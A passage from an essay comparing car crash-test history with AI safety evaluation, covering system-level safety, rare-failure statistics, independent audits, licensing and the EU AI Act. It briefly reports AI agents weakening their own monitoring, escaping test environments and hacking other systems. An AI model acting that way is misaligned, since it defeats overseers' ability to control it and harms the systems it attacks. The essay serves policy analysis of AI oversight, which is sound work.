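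IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Publishing the results also seems to have led carmakers to improve passenger-side protection. A year later, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating in the first official passenger-side tests, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017). These were different models from those tested earlier, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

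IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) describes the general method. Researchers study how people die in cars that do well in the existing tests, and build the next test around what they find. The last column of the table gives Schumacher and colleagues' estimates of how much lower the death rate for people wearing seat belts was in good-rated cars than in the rest.

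| Test | Introduced | What earlier tests had missed | Lower death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (40%) | 1995 | Many frontal crashes involve only part of the front | 19% |
| Side impact | 2003 | SUVs and pickups strike at head height | 47% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | Impacts at the corner miss the main structure | 20% |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | Some carmakers had strengthened only one side | 3% |

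An earlier study that adjusted for differences such as drivers' age found a smaller benefit from the driver-side test, a 12 percent difference between cars rated good and those rated poor. The passenger-side test has so far done little for belted occupants. Crash protection also still has gaps. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* reports that only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating when IIHS added a rear passenger to its oldest test.

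These checks against real deaths justify crash tests better than physical theory alone does. Carmakers had the theory and still left the corners of their cars weak, and the insurers found the weakness by studying real crashes. Few AI benchmarks have had a comparable check.

### Should evaluators test the model or the whole system?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research concentrates too much on the model. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of how accurately a system classifies things.) The paper credits Nader with showing that responsibility for car crashes extended throughout society, and that crashes were not isolated mistakes by drivers. It argues that safety is likewise a property of the whole system of people, companies, incentives and rules in which a model operates, and that no benchmark score can therefore establish it.

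One of their examples is a program that picked out patients for extra medical care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

They are also sceptical of relying on a human supervisor. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. People who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration. This is a problem for Stanovsky and colleagues' own proposal to replace benchmarks with compulsory human oversight for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and warnings for low-risk ones. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that a supervisor can end up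 approving a system's decisions without checking them, and want research on how to prevent this.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from "hypothetical future inventions". They think such questions distract from harm happening now, much of it to people already marginalised.

Nader only partly supports their argument. He complained that the three Es left out the car, and in Kahane's count, particular parts of the car account for most of the lives saved. But seat belts saved far fewer lives until states made people wear them, so the history supports work on both the product and the system around it.

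Researchers who study severe AI risks accept much of this criticism. Brundage and colleagues agree that testing models in isolation is not enough, because risk comes from the way software, hardware and management interact. But they reject waiting for harm to occur before studying it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the first accident might be far worse.

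Mythos 5's attack and the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, both from 2026, show that some of the dangers are also no longer hypothetical. They also show why a model's own tendencies matter, since a safe system is much harder to design when one of its parts may work against the safeguards. But Kroll and colleagues still have a point, because by Anthropic's account, people chose to run the British test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

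### Learning from accidents

Road crashes gave researchers a lot of data. IIHS could justify a test for the right-front passenger seat partly because more than 1,600 people in that seat died in frontal crashes in 2014. For AI, the public record consists mostly of incidents that companies choose to disclose, such as the 19 cases OpenAI disclosed.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when

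p ≈ 3/n

so after 3,000 clean tasks, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that still allows for almost 1,000 serious failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent's real work resembles the test and that it behaves the same way in both.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a new kind of car would have to cover about 270 million miles without a death to show, from driving alone, that it was safer than average. Crash tests avoid this problem by staging crashes. AI evaluators do something similar when they build a scenario that gives a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. But they have to think of the failure first, whereas Cornell's researchers learned from police officers' and doctors' records that people were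 being thrown out of car doors.

Reports of near misses could fill part of the gap. Kroll and colleagues recommend treating small anomalies as information, and point to aviation and medicine, where reporting schemes let people disclose hazards without fear of punishment. Such reporting should work well for common kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, but it would help less with a failure that gives no warning or that only a much more capable system could cause.

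### Audits and legal powers

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine AI companies as well as their models, with access to confidential information about training, security and how managers make decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of advanced AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what a company says about itself. The third and fourth are not feasible yet, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

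They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. A car changes little after it leaves the factory, but a company can change an AI system every week.

Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or insure against their failures, and these organisations might gain business from such audits. Auditors paid by the companies they audit also have a reason to be lenient. The proposal addresses this with rules on disclosing financial ties and with waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent research into other ways to pay for audits.

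*Certified Safe* would require a government licence, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars. A company would need permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one, much as aircraft makers do. The proposal lists designing reliable experiments as one of its five main challenges. Stanovsky and colleagues would say that researchers cannot do this until they understand much better how models work.

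The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher. By comparison, the cap on fines in the 1966 Safety Act was worth about two hours of GM's profit.

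Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

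The Commission will also need measurements it can defend when a company disputes them. In 1972 a US court sided with American carmakers in a dispute over the test dummy. European courts apply different law, but an AI company facing a fine could raise a similar objection to a benchmark whose score changes by 20 points when someone rewords the questions.
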